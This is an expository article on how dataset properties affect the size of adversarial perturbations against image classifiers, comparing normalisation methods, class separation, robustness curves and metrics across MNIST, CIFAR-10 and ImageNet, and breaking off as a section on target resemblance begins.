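# How dataset structure affects the size of adversarial perturbations

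## Adversarial perturbations and the dataset properties that may govern their size

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. Much of the research on these perturbations concerns the classifier's design and training, and ways to attack or defend it. The training images also matter. Datasets differ in how alike their classes look, whether a class contains one kind of picture or several quite different kinds, and the resolution and contrast of their pictures. Any of these differences might affect how large a perturbation must be to change the label.

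### Images as points and perturbations as distances

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each value to lie between 0 and 1, a common convention. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each image is a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number in the list, and two images with similar values at every pixel lie close together.

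A classifier divides pixel space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, describe a perturbation as an arrow that carries an image across this surface, and the arrow's length is the amount of change. The shortest such arrow is the minimal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define its length as

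$$\Delta(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x),$$

where x is the image, r the perturbation and k̂ the label that the classifier returns. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, which computes f(x) = w·x + b and goes by the sign of the result. Its boundary is flat, the shortest way across is at right angles to it, and the distance is |f(x)| divided by the length of w. Deep neural networks have curved boundaries and no such formula.

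Which perturbation is shortest depends on the norm used to measure length. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1.0 in both norms. Changing all 784 values of a small greyscale image by 0.1 has size 0.1 in L∞ but 2.8 in L2. This gap widens as images get bigger, which is one reason sizes need normalising before comparing datasets. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

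The size of the minimal perturbation also depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, the target class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The minimal untargeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of the minimal targeted ones. If a dataset contains cars and trucks that look much alike, an untargeted attack on a car may need only a small perturbation, but its size doesn't indicate how large a perturbation would be needed to change the label to "frog".

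### Minimal size and robust accuracy

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, distinguishes two ways of measuring how well a classifier resists attack. The first is to find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image. The second is to fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attack may make, and measure robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack at that budget.

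An image counts towards robust accuracy at a perturbation budget ε if the classifier labels it correctly and its minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at a single ε is thus one point on a curve, and the full set of minimal sizes gives the whole curve. Two classifiers trained on different datasets could both have a robust accuracy of 50% at the same ε, while the most resistant tenth of the images might need twice ε in one dataset and ten times ε in the other.

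A robust accuracy also means little without its perturbation budget. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists typical L∞ budgets of 0.1 for handwritten digits, 0.031 for small colour photographs and 0.005 for a set of larger photographs. If two classifiers have the same robust accuracy, one on the digits and the other on the larger photographs, they were tested against perturbations that differ twentyfold in size.

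### How attacks find perturbations, and why they overestimate

The four attacks that recur in this literature all use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the classifier's output.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step: it moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's error.
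- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test.
- DeepFool treats the boundary near the current image as flat, steps to the nearest point on that flat approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
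- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a sum of two terms, the distance from the original image and a penalty for not yet having the target label.

FGSM and PGD work within a preset limit on perturbation size, so they are suited to measuring robust accuracy. To measure minimal perturbation size, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are suitable because they search for small perturbations.

None of the four attacks is guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation, so each gives only an upper bound on its size. If an attack flips the label with a perturbation of size 0.05, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.05. It may be smaller, because the attack follows the local slope and can settle in a local minimum that isn't the smallest overall.

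On very small networks, researchers can check how loose the bound is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on ten images, targeting each of the nine possible wrong labels for every image. It ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on all 90 cases, then narrowed down the true minimum distance with a verification program, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Under L∞, the program finished in 38 cases. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The average gap was about 12%, though in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result.

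Proofs can also give lower bounds on the minimum perturbation size, but these may be even looser. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that, for some small digit-classification networks, the best certified lower bound under L∞ was less than half the true minimum. Computing the exact minimum is generally infeasible for large networks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that even robust accuracy at a fixed budget is NP-hard to compute and hard to approximate well.

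The overestimate varies between datasets, so it distorts comparisons between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations as a fraction of each image's L2 norm. For one network on handwritten digits, the average was 0.20 with DeepFool and 1.0 with FGSM. For a network on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM. The digits therefore needed perturbations about 100 times larger than the photographs did according to DeepFool, but only about 21 times larger according to FGSM. Part of the discrepancy comes from the way they ran FGSM, with a single ε per dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images. Even so, the reliability of a ratio between two datasets depends on the attack used to measure it.

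### Adversarial training

The training method also changes the size of adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the classifier is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with FGSM. On digits, the training cut one type of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues reformulated adversarial training as two nested steps, in which the inner step finds the worst perturbation within the budget and the outer step adjusts the classifier to withstand it. Their best networks reached more than 89% robust accuracy on digits and 46% on small photographs, which were strong results for 2017.

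Carlini and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that the training method affects the minimal size of a perturbation. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the same images. In the 35 cases where their program finished for both, the average true minimum was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one, 4.2 times as large. A difference that large can easily mask an effect of the data, so a comparison of datasets has to hold the training method fixed.

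### The datasets

Most experiments use a few public datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its pixels are close to binary (ink or no ink), and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should therefore tolerate unusually large changes. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built Fashion-MNIST as a replacement for MNIST, with the same format and number of images, showing ten types of clothing, shoes and bags from an online shop. They left out white products, which had too little contrast with the background. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify, and one standard classifier in their tests got 97.3% of MNIST right but 89.7% of Fashion-MNIST. Several of its classes (T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt) have much the same outline.

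CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has over 600,000 digit images in the same format, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. It has the same labels as MNIST, but its images are cropped from street photographs. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, usually with 1,000 classes, and some studies use a subset called Restricted ImageNet.

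### Multimodality, resemblance and separation

Class multimodality is the degree to which a class consists of separate clusters. (The term is unrelated here to models that handle both images and text.) For example, merging CIFAR-10's automobiles, ships and airplanes into one "vehicle" class produces a class with at least three clusters, since ships and cars have little in common visually. Merging also affects measurement, because an attack on a car can no longer succeed by making the classifier output "ship".

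Resemblance between classes can mean two things. Natural images of different classes may look alike, as cars and trucks do, which is a property of the dataset that does not depend on the classifier. An adversarial example may also resemble its target class, which depends on the classifier and the attack as well as the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues give an example that lacks this second kind of resemblance. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s and computed the most damaging perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.25. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at the perturbation would not readily recognise anything in it related to 3s and 7s.

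Class separation puts a number on the first kind of resemblance. It is the smallest distance between any two images in a dataset that carry different labels. Yang and colleagues write it as 2r, and they measured it in L∞ by exact search:

| Dataset | Separation within the training set | Separation between test and training images | Typical budget ε | Training-set separation divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
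| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Separation is a minimum over all pairs, so a single bad pair can reduce it to zero. SVHN contains the same image under more than one label, and Yang and colleagues obtained a separation of 0.094 only after removing three of its 73,257 examples. They also excluded a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

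In every row the separation is at least three times the budget. Yang and colleagues prove that for any data with separation 2r, some classifier is accurate and withstands every perturbation up to size r. Actual classifiers can be much less robust. For MNIST r is about 0.37, but the ordinary digit network of Carlini and colleagues had an average minimal perturbation of 0.038, about a tenth of that, in the cases their program could settle. Its decision boundary was much closer to the images than the data required. So separation may well matter, but it cannot fully explain the sizes of the perturbations that attacks find.

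### What researchers have studied so far

Xiong and colleagues searched the main machine-learning, vision, language and security venues in May 2023, sifted 4,359 candidate papers and ended up with 77 that link data to robustness. They sort the findings under eight properties:

| Property | Meaning | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | How many training examples there are | Robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone |
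| Dimensionality | How many numbers describe each example | More dimensions go with greater vulnerability |
| Distribution | The statistical shape of the data | Some shapes are more robust; near-binary features do better than bell-shaped ones |
| Density | How closely examples lie together, often within a class | Adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
| Concentration | How fast a set of errors grows when it expands by ε in every direction | High concentration caps the robustness of any imperfect classifier |
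| Separation | How far apart the classes lie | Greater distance goes with lower vulnerability |
| Label quality | Whether labels are correct and specific | Wrong or coarse labels go with greater vulnerability |
| Domain-specific | For images, how fast pixel values change across the picture | A varied mix of fast and slow changes in the training images helps |

The survey gives multimodality no heading of its own. Near the end, it lists "small disjuncts", meaning small separate clusters of one class scattered through the input space, among the properties that matter for ordinary accuracy but that the 77 papers do not discuss. The closest property in the table is label quality, which covers how coarse a label is ("vehicle" is coarser than "ship"). But a class with a coarse label could still form a single cluster, and one with a very specific label could form two. Density does not measure multimodality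 either, since a class may be dense inside each of its clusters and empty between them.

Xiong and colleagues also criticize most papers for varying one property at a time, even though the properties are hard to change independently. For instance, removing dimensions can bring classes closer together.

That difficulty affects each kind of evidence differently. A proof can isolate one property completely, but usually only for an idealised dataset, such as a mixture of Gaussian clouds, and real photographs may not behave the same way. Experiments that alter images or regroup classes can establish cause if the alteration changes only what it is meant to change. The "vehicle" merger, for example, also reduces the number of classes. Comparisons of existing datasets use realistic images, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in colour, resolution, contrast and subject, so comparing them can reveal little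 more than a correlation. Human judgements address only whether a perturbed image has come to look like its target class, which pixel distances cannot settle.

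## Comparing perturbation sizes across datasets

The raw size of an adversarial perturbation depends on the dataset as well as on the classifier's robustness, so equal sizes on two datasets do not imply equal robustness. Suppose an L2 perturbation of 1.0 is enough to change the label of both an MNIST digit and an ImageNet photograph, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the digit's 784 values, the perturbation shifts each by about 0.036. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each shifts by only 0.0026, less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The images also differ in other ways that can affect perturbation size. Nearly all of the digit's pixels are pure black or white, while the photograph has many mid-tones, and one image may be closer than the other to images of other classes.

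Researchers mostly deal with the problem by choosing a different perturbation budget for each dataset. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the customary L∞ budgets (0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10) and know of no paper that justifies them. Two more recent papers briefly give reasons for their choices. *SORA* (2026) cuts the budget from 8/255 to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a greyscale dataset, to keep the changes imperceptible and the true labels intact. *QShield* (2026) allows larger perturbations on MNIST because MNIST's pixels are close to binary.

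Choices like these can suit each dataset and still make comparisons between datasets misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses three datasets of small greyscale images, and its adversarially trained neural networks have training budgets of 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST (Japanese characters) and 24/255 on QMNIST (handwritten digits). Whatever the data, a network trained against 24/255 will usually withstand larger perturbations than one trained against 8/255. But the study tests its ten-class models at the same list of L∞ budgets, from 0 to 55/255, which is better for comparing datasets.

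The alternative to comparing raw perturbation sizes is to normalise them by dividing by some property of the images, the classes or the classifier. The result depends heavily on which property is chosen. This section uses two common L∞ budgets as a running example, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Pixel range

The simplest normalisation divides by the range of possible pixel values:

$$\epsilon_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{raw}}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}.$$

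The CIFAR-10 budget of 8 brightness steps on the scale from 0 to 255 equals 8/255, or 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale equals about 77 brightness steps, 9.6 times the CIFAR-10 budget.

Perturbation sizes can be compared directly only when they are in the same units, and papers differ in the units they use. Some state the budget, the largest perturbation allowed, in whole brightness steps, and others state it as a fraction of the full brightness range. Many researchers also divide pixel values by the dataset's standard deviation before giving them to the network. If that deviation is 0.25, a budget of 0.031 on the original scale becomes 0.124.

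Dividing by the range of possible pixel values does not account for how much of that range an image uses. A change of 0.1 is half the span of a foggy photograph whose values all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but a tenth of the span of a digit image that runs from black to white.

### Root-mean-square change

The L2 norm grows with the number of pixel values, N, even when the typical change per value stays the same. Dividing by the square root of N removes that growth:

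$$\text{RMS}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad N = \text{height} \times \text{width} \times \text{channels}.$$

The same square root converts an L∞ budget to an L2 budget. If all N values change by the full L∞ budget, the perturbation's L2 norm is that budget times √N, the largest possible within the budget. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule for any Lp norm as ε_p = ε_∞ N^(1/p).

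| Images | N | √N | L∞ budget | Largest possible L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

The choice of norm can therefore reverse a ranking. The MNIST budget is 9.6 times as large as the photograph's in L∞ but about a third smaller in L2. The root-mean-square change gives the same ordering as L∞, since a perturbation that uses the whole budget has an RMS of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on the other two.

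The L2 norms in the table are upper limits, and attacks often stay well below them. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compares several attacks on ImageNet photographs with the same L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps. PGD produced perturbations with an RMS of about 7 steps, because its gradients are large at a few pixels and small at most others. Two variants of PGD that carry momentum from one iteration to the next reached about 12. FGSM moves every pixel to the limit and so comes close to 16. On a 224 by 224 photograph, an RMS of 7 steps is an L2 norm of about 10.7, less than half the converted budget of 24.3.

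Clipping causes a further gap between nominal and actual size. Pixel values can't go below black or above white, so an attack has to cut off any change that goes past those limits. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes this shrinkage for random noise and gives an exact method for scaling the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping. The effect differs between datasets. If every pixel in an image of a digit is pure black or pure white, and each value moves up or down by 0.3 at random, about half of the changes are clipped away and the L2 norm drops from 8.4 to about 5.9. A photograph with only mid-tones would lose nothing. Adversarial changes aren't random, so their loss will differ, but it is safer to measure the perturbation after clipping.

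RMS also doesn't reflect where in the image the change falls. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has an RMS of 0.036, the same as changing every pixel by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nor does RMS depend on whether the original image is bold or faint.

### Size relative to the image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues address the last point by dividing each minimal perturbation by the L2 norm of the image it alters, and averaging over the test set D:

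$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Here r̂(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds. Both norms grow with √N, so the ratio equals the RMS change divided by the RMS pixel value. It accounts for the number of pixels and the overall strength of the image. Two CIFAR-10 networks averaged 0.023 and 0.030, well below the 0.20 for one MNIST network and well above the 0.0019 for ImageNet. Another MNIST network averaged 0.11, so the choice of network matters too.

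Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the inverse of this ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio, to defend their conversion rule. They note that natural photographs have roughly the same statistics at any resolution, so shrinking or cropping a photograph leaves its average squared pixel value about the same. A budget that grows with √N in L2 therefore keeps the ratio constant. They chose this ratio because it corresponds to a physical ratio of power, and they think the eye is sensitive to that. They grant that the eye also responds differently to fine and coarse patterns, and they claim only to get the order of magnitude right.

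Their argument covers one photograph at several resolutions and doesn't apply to comparisons between photographs and digits. The norm of an image measures its brightness, which is a poor measure of contrast. A white digit on black that fills a fifth of its 784 pixels has a norm of 12.5. Swapping black and white doubles the norm to 25.0. A perturbation of size 1.0 is then 8% of the first image's norm and 4% of the second's, even though the digit is equally legible in both and a classifier trained on the swapped images could have exactly the same minimal perturbations. MNIST images are mostly black, which lowers their norms and raises their relative perturbation sizes. This may explain some of the gap between MNIST and the photographs in DeepFool's figures. Subtracting each image's mean before taking the norm would remove most of the problem.

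### Size relative to class separation

A perturbation can also be large or small compared with the distance between classes. With a class separation of 2r, the normalised size is

$$s(x) = \frac{\Delta(x)}{r},$$

where Δ(x) is the minimal perturbation in the same norm as r. The divisor is half the separation for a simple reason. Take the closest two images with different labels. The point midway between them is r away from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. So no classifier can withstand perturbations of size r on both images. Risse and colleagues put the start of this unavoidable conflict at the full distance, where a perturbation can turn one image into the other. That is too late, because the conflict begins at the midpoint.

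The separations that Yang and colleagues measured on the training sets give an r of about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore 0.81 of r, and the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 0.30 of r. The MNIST budget is 9.6 times the CIFAR-10 budget in raw L∞ size, but only 2.7 times relative to the separation.

This is the only one of the five normalisations that uses the labels, and it measures a classifier's robustness relative to the maximum the data permit. The first of its two drawbacks is that r comes from a single pair of images, so it can fall as a dataset grows. Risse and colleagues found a smallest L∞ distance of 0.88 between MNIST classes in a sample of 10,000 images, while Yang and colleagues found 0.737 in the full training set of 60,000. Ratios for datasets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if r is computed from samples of equal size.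 The average distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in another class would be more stable, but it gives no guarantee for the closest pair.

The second drawback is that dividing by the separation removes the effect under study when the question is whether well-separated classes need larger perturbations. A researcher with that question should plot the minimal perturbation against r instead.

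### Size relative to random noise

Perturbation sizes can be normalised by dividing the size of an image's minimal perturbation by the level of random noise that causes errors on that image. This level is the smallest standard deviation σ at which the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of the image, when independent Gaussian noise is added to every pixel value. It depends on the classifier as well as the data.

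For a linear classifier the result is known in advance. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the distance from an image x₀ to the nearest error as

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma(x_0,\mu)\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where E is the set of points that the classifier gets wrong, μ is the error rate in noise, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points straight at the flat boundary can cause an error, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

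The full noise vector is much longer, because it also moves the image in all the other directions. Its typical L2 norm is σ√N, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image at the same σ. An error rate of only 1% under random perturbations of this size therefore implies an adversarial perturbation about 24 times smaller.

Earlier work derived the same square root by comparing the minimal perturbation with the distance an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for linear classifiers the random distance is larger by a factor of about √N. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the proof to boundaries that curve only slightly over the distances involved. They also showed that the factor falls to √(N/m) when an attacker can search only a random subspace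 of m dimensions, so an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimal one.

These results limit how useful the noise ratio is for comparing datasets. Dividing the minimal perturbation by the length of the noise gives a number that depends mostly on how many pixels the images have. Dividing by σ avoids that, but for any flat boundary the ratio is 2.33, however far apart the classes are. If the minimal perturbations for one dataset are ten times as large as for another, the amount of noise tolerated will also be ten times as large, so the ratio will be the same for both.

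The ratio is instead useful for checking whether adversarial perturbations are smaller than the errors in noise would suggest. Ford and colleagues compared the two quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to estimate the minimal perturbation. Most test images lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, with a boundary farther away than the line predicts. They also cite a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape: if a share μ < 1/2 of noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

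One of their examples shows that a distance predicted from noise should be compared with an attack's distance only when both are for the same wrong label. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which predicts a distance of 0.246 to that label. A targeted attack reached that label at a distance of 0.189, while an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024.

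### Robustness curves

All five normalisations rescale a size, but a comparison also has to deal with the spread of sizes within a dataset. A robustness curve does this by showing, for every ε, the share of test inputs for which some point within distance ε gets a wrong label:

$$R_d^f(\epsilon) = P\big(\exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') \ne y\big).$$

Here f is the classifier, d the distance, and y the correct label. The curve is one minus the robust accuracy at each budget. Attacks overestimate minimal perturbations, so a measured curve lies at or below the true one.

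Risse and colleagues argue that comparing classifiers at a single perturbation budget gives unreliable robustness rankings, and their CIFAR-10 results support this. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error rate of 38%, the lowest of five networks. At 8/255, its error rate was 92%, higher than that of three of the others. The error rate of a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its error rose from 43% to 73% over the same range. They also prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset with two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness that they checked, 12 reported a single budget.

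The order of two datasets can also reverse, and whether it does can depend on the norm. Switching norms only stretches a linear classifier's curve horizontally, but the amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers may cross in L2 and not in L∞.

Training also affects the shape of a curve, and its effect is easy to mistake for a property of the images. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained against perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both curves changed slope near 0.1. They suspect that training had pushed the decision boundary only slightly more than 0.1 away from the images.

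### The area under the accuracy curve

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the curve to one number so that they can compare classifiers with unequal accuracy on clean images. With f(ε) now standing for the accuracy under attack at budget ε, their metric is

$$R = \frac{\int_{\epsilon_0}^{\epsilon_1} f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_0)\,f(\epsilon_0)}.$$

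The integral is the area under the accuracy curve between two budgets. Dividing it by the width of the interval gives the average accuracy, and dividing that by f(ε₀) gives R, the average as a share of the starting accuracy. R is 1 if the attack has no effect and near 0 if it succeeds almost everywhere. Subtracting 1 from R gives the average relative change in accuracy.

As an example, suppose a digit classifier has accuracies of 96%, 84%, 60% and 36% at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines, gives an area of

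0.1 × (0.48 + 0.84 + 0.60 + 0.18) = 0.210.

R is then 0.210 / (0.96 × 0.3) = 0.73. Now suppose a photograph classifier scores 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Its average accuracy over the interval is 58%, compared with 70% for the digit classifier, but its R is also 0.73 because both classifiers lose the same proportion of their accuracy at each step. Kunhardt and colleagues wanted this correction for differences in starting accuracy.

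If ε₀ is 0 and the attack always finds the minimal perturbation, R is the average minimal perturbation of the correctly labelled images divided by ε₁, with any perturbation larger than ε₁ counted as ε₁. In the example, the average minimal perturbation is 0.73 × 0.3, or about 0.22. R is therefore still a raw size divided by a constant that the researcher picks.

R therefore doesn't correct for image scale. Halving the contrast of every digit, and adapting the classifier to match, halves every minimal perturbation. The accuracies at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are then the original classifier's accuracies at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If those are 60%, 12% and 0%, R drops from 0.73 to 0.42, although the digits are no harder to tell apart relative to their contrast. Halving the interval to end at 0.15 would bring R back to 0.73. Any of the dataset-based normalisations could set the interval this way, but Kunhardt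 and colleagues used 0 to 0.3 for every dataset when they compared MNIST, CIFAR-10 and blends of the two. They enlarged MNIST to 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, which equalises the number of pixel values but not the contrast.

Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R misleads when chance levels differ. Guessing gets 50% right with two equally common classes and 10% right with ten. If a perfect classifier drops to chance accuracy at the smallest budget, its R is therefore about 0.5 with two classes and about 0.1 with ten. They suggest d′ instead, a measure from signal detection theory that accounts for guessing.

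How much the chance level matters depends on the attack. A strong attack can push accuracy far below chance. In tests by Risse and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network got every image wrong at 8/255. Kunhardt and colleagues used FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack, and some of their CIFAR-10 curves rose back towards chance at large budgets. The chance level is directly relevant to experiments that merge classes, because every merger raises it.

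### Letting the dataset set the budget

Risse and colleagues conclude that a perturbation budget has to fit the dataset's scale. Their clearest example is a dataset of German traffic signs, where the closest two images of different classes are only 0.07 apart in L∞. Robustness to an L∞ budget of 0.3, which is reasonable to require on MNIST, is impossible there, and even 8/255 is just under half the distance between those two images.

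Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, turn this idea into a metric. They compute half the class separation, add random noise drawn uniformly within that distance to the test images, and report the relative change in accuracy:

$$\text{MSCR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

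Minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR) is the relative change in a classifier's accuracy under noise scaled to the minimal separation between classes. The proof by Yang and colleagues covers this noise level, so a classifier could in principle avoid any loss. On CIFAR-10 the noise distance is 0.106, or 27 brightness steps. The accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 91.7% to 59.3%, an MSCR of −35%. A network trained on noise of up to 0.07 had an MSCR of only −0.4%, though its clean accuracy was three percentage points lower.

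The metric uses random corruption and would need to be changed to work for adversarial perturbations. Its CIFAR-10 distance is more than three times 8/255, a distance at which an ordinary network already misclassifies every image under attack. If a worst-case attack replaced the noise, ordinary networks would all score −100%. Using a fixed fraction of r, such as a tenth, would still tie the distance to the dataset and let networks' scores differ. Siedel and colleagues saw nothing special at their chosen distance, and they accept that other noise levels also rank classifiers sensibly.

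A proposal from 2025 sets the budget by its effect. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, work with tables of data instead of images. They define the success rate of an attack as

$$\eta(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\text{AdvAcc}(\epsilon)}{\text{Acc}}$$

and look for the ε at which it reaches 10%. Here Acc is the clean accuracy and AdvAcc the robust accuracy. They first train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, without any defence. An exact solver then checks which test examples have an adversarial example within the current ε, and the algorithm adjusts ε and repeats. Across six datasets the L∞ budgets ran from 0.00015 for a fraud-detection dataset to 0.06 for German credit records, a 400-fold range.

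This budget, ε, is itself a measure of minimal perturbations, because a tenth of the correctly labelled examples have a minimal perturbation no larger than ε. Dividing other perturbation sizes by ε would cancel much of the difference between datasets, as the noise ratio does. The budget also depends on the model, and deeper trees tended to give smaller budgets on the larger datasets. Gerlach and colleagues later tuned a new set of undefended forests and attacked them at the chosen budgets, which were meant to remove a tenth of the accuracy. Median accuracy fell from 73% to 70% on the credit records and from 77% to 10% on the fraud data.

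*TabAttackBench* (2025) chooses perturbation budgets by finding where the success rate stops rising. That point varies so much that direct comparison across datasets and models is unsound, according to the paper. It then uses the most common value for each attack, 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, on all datasets and models. This makes the benchmark uniform, but perturbations of the same raw size are still not comparable across datasets.

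No formula corrects for the selection of test images. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected hard-to-perturb photographs of ImageNet categories. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, a standard network labelled 26% of these photographs correctly and none of those in a comparison set. Some gap was inevitable because they chose the photographs for robustness, but its size shows how much a small or filtered test set could distort a comparison.

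The right measure depends on the question:

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Size divided by pixel range | Are the sizes in the same units? | Number of pixels (in L2), contrast, class separation |
| RMS change, ‖δ‖₂/√N | How much does a typical pixel value change? | Contrast, class separation, where the change falls |
| Size relative to the image, ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂ | How strong is the perturbation compared with the image? | Background brightness, class separation |
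| Size relative to separation, Δ/r | How much of the robustness that the data permit does the classifier achieve? | Sample size and dependence on one closest pair |
| Size relative to noise, Δ/σ | Are adversarial perturbations smaller than errors in noise predict? | Cancels most differences between datasets |
| Robustness curve | Does a ranking hold at every budget? | Image scale, unless the horizontal axis is normalised |
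| R | How quickly does accuracy fall from its starting level? | Image scale, chance level |
| MSCR | How much accuracy does random noise cost when the classes need not overlap? | Worst-case perturbations |
| Budget for 10% attack success | What size costs a given model a tenth of its accuracy? | Choice of model |

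## Measuring how much an adversarial example resembles its target class

Two perturbations of the same size can move an image in different directions. One might give a car something of a frog's outline while the other adds a faint speckle, and a classifier may label both results "frog". The two differ in target resemblance, which is how much closer the adversarial example is to the target class than the original image is. Evidence about target resemblance comes from what people see in perturbed images and from calculations on the pixel values or on features that a neural network extracts from them.

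### The fraction of the way to the target class

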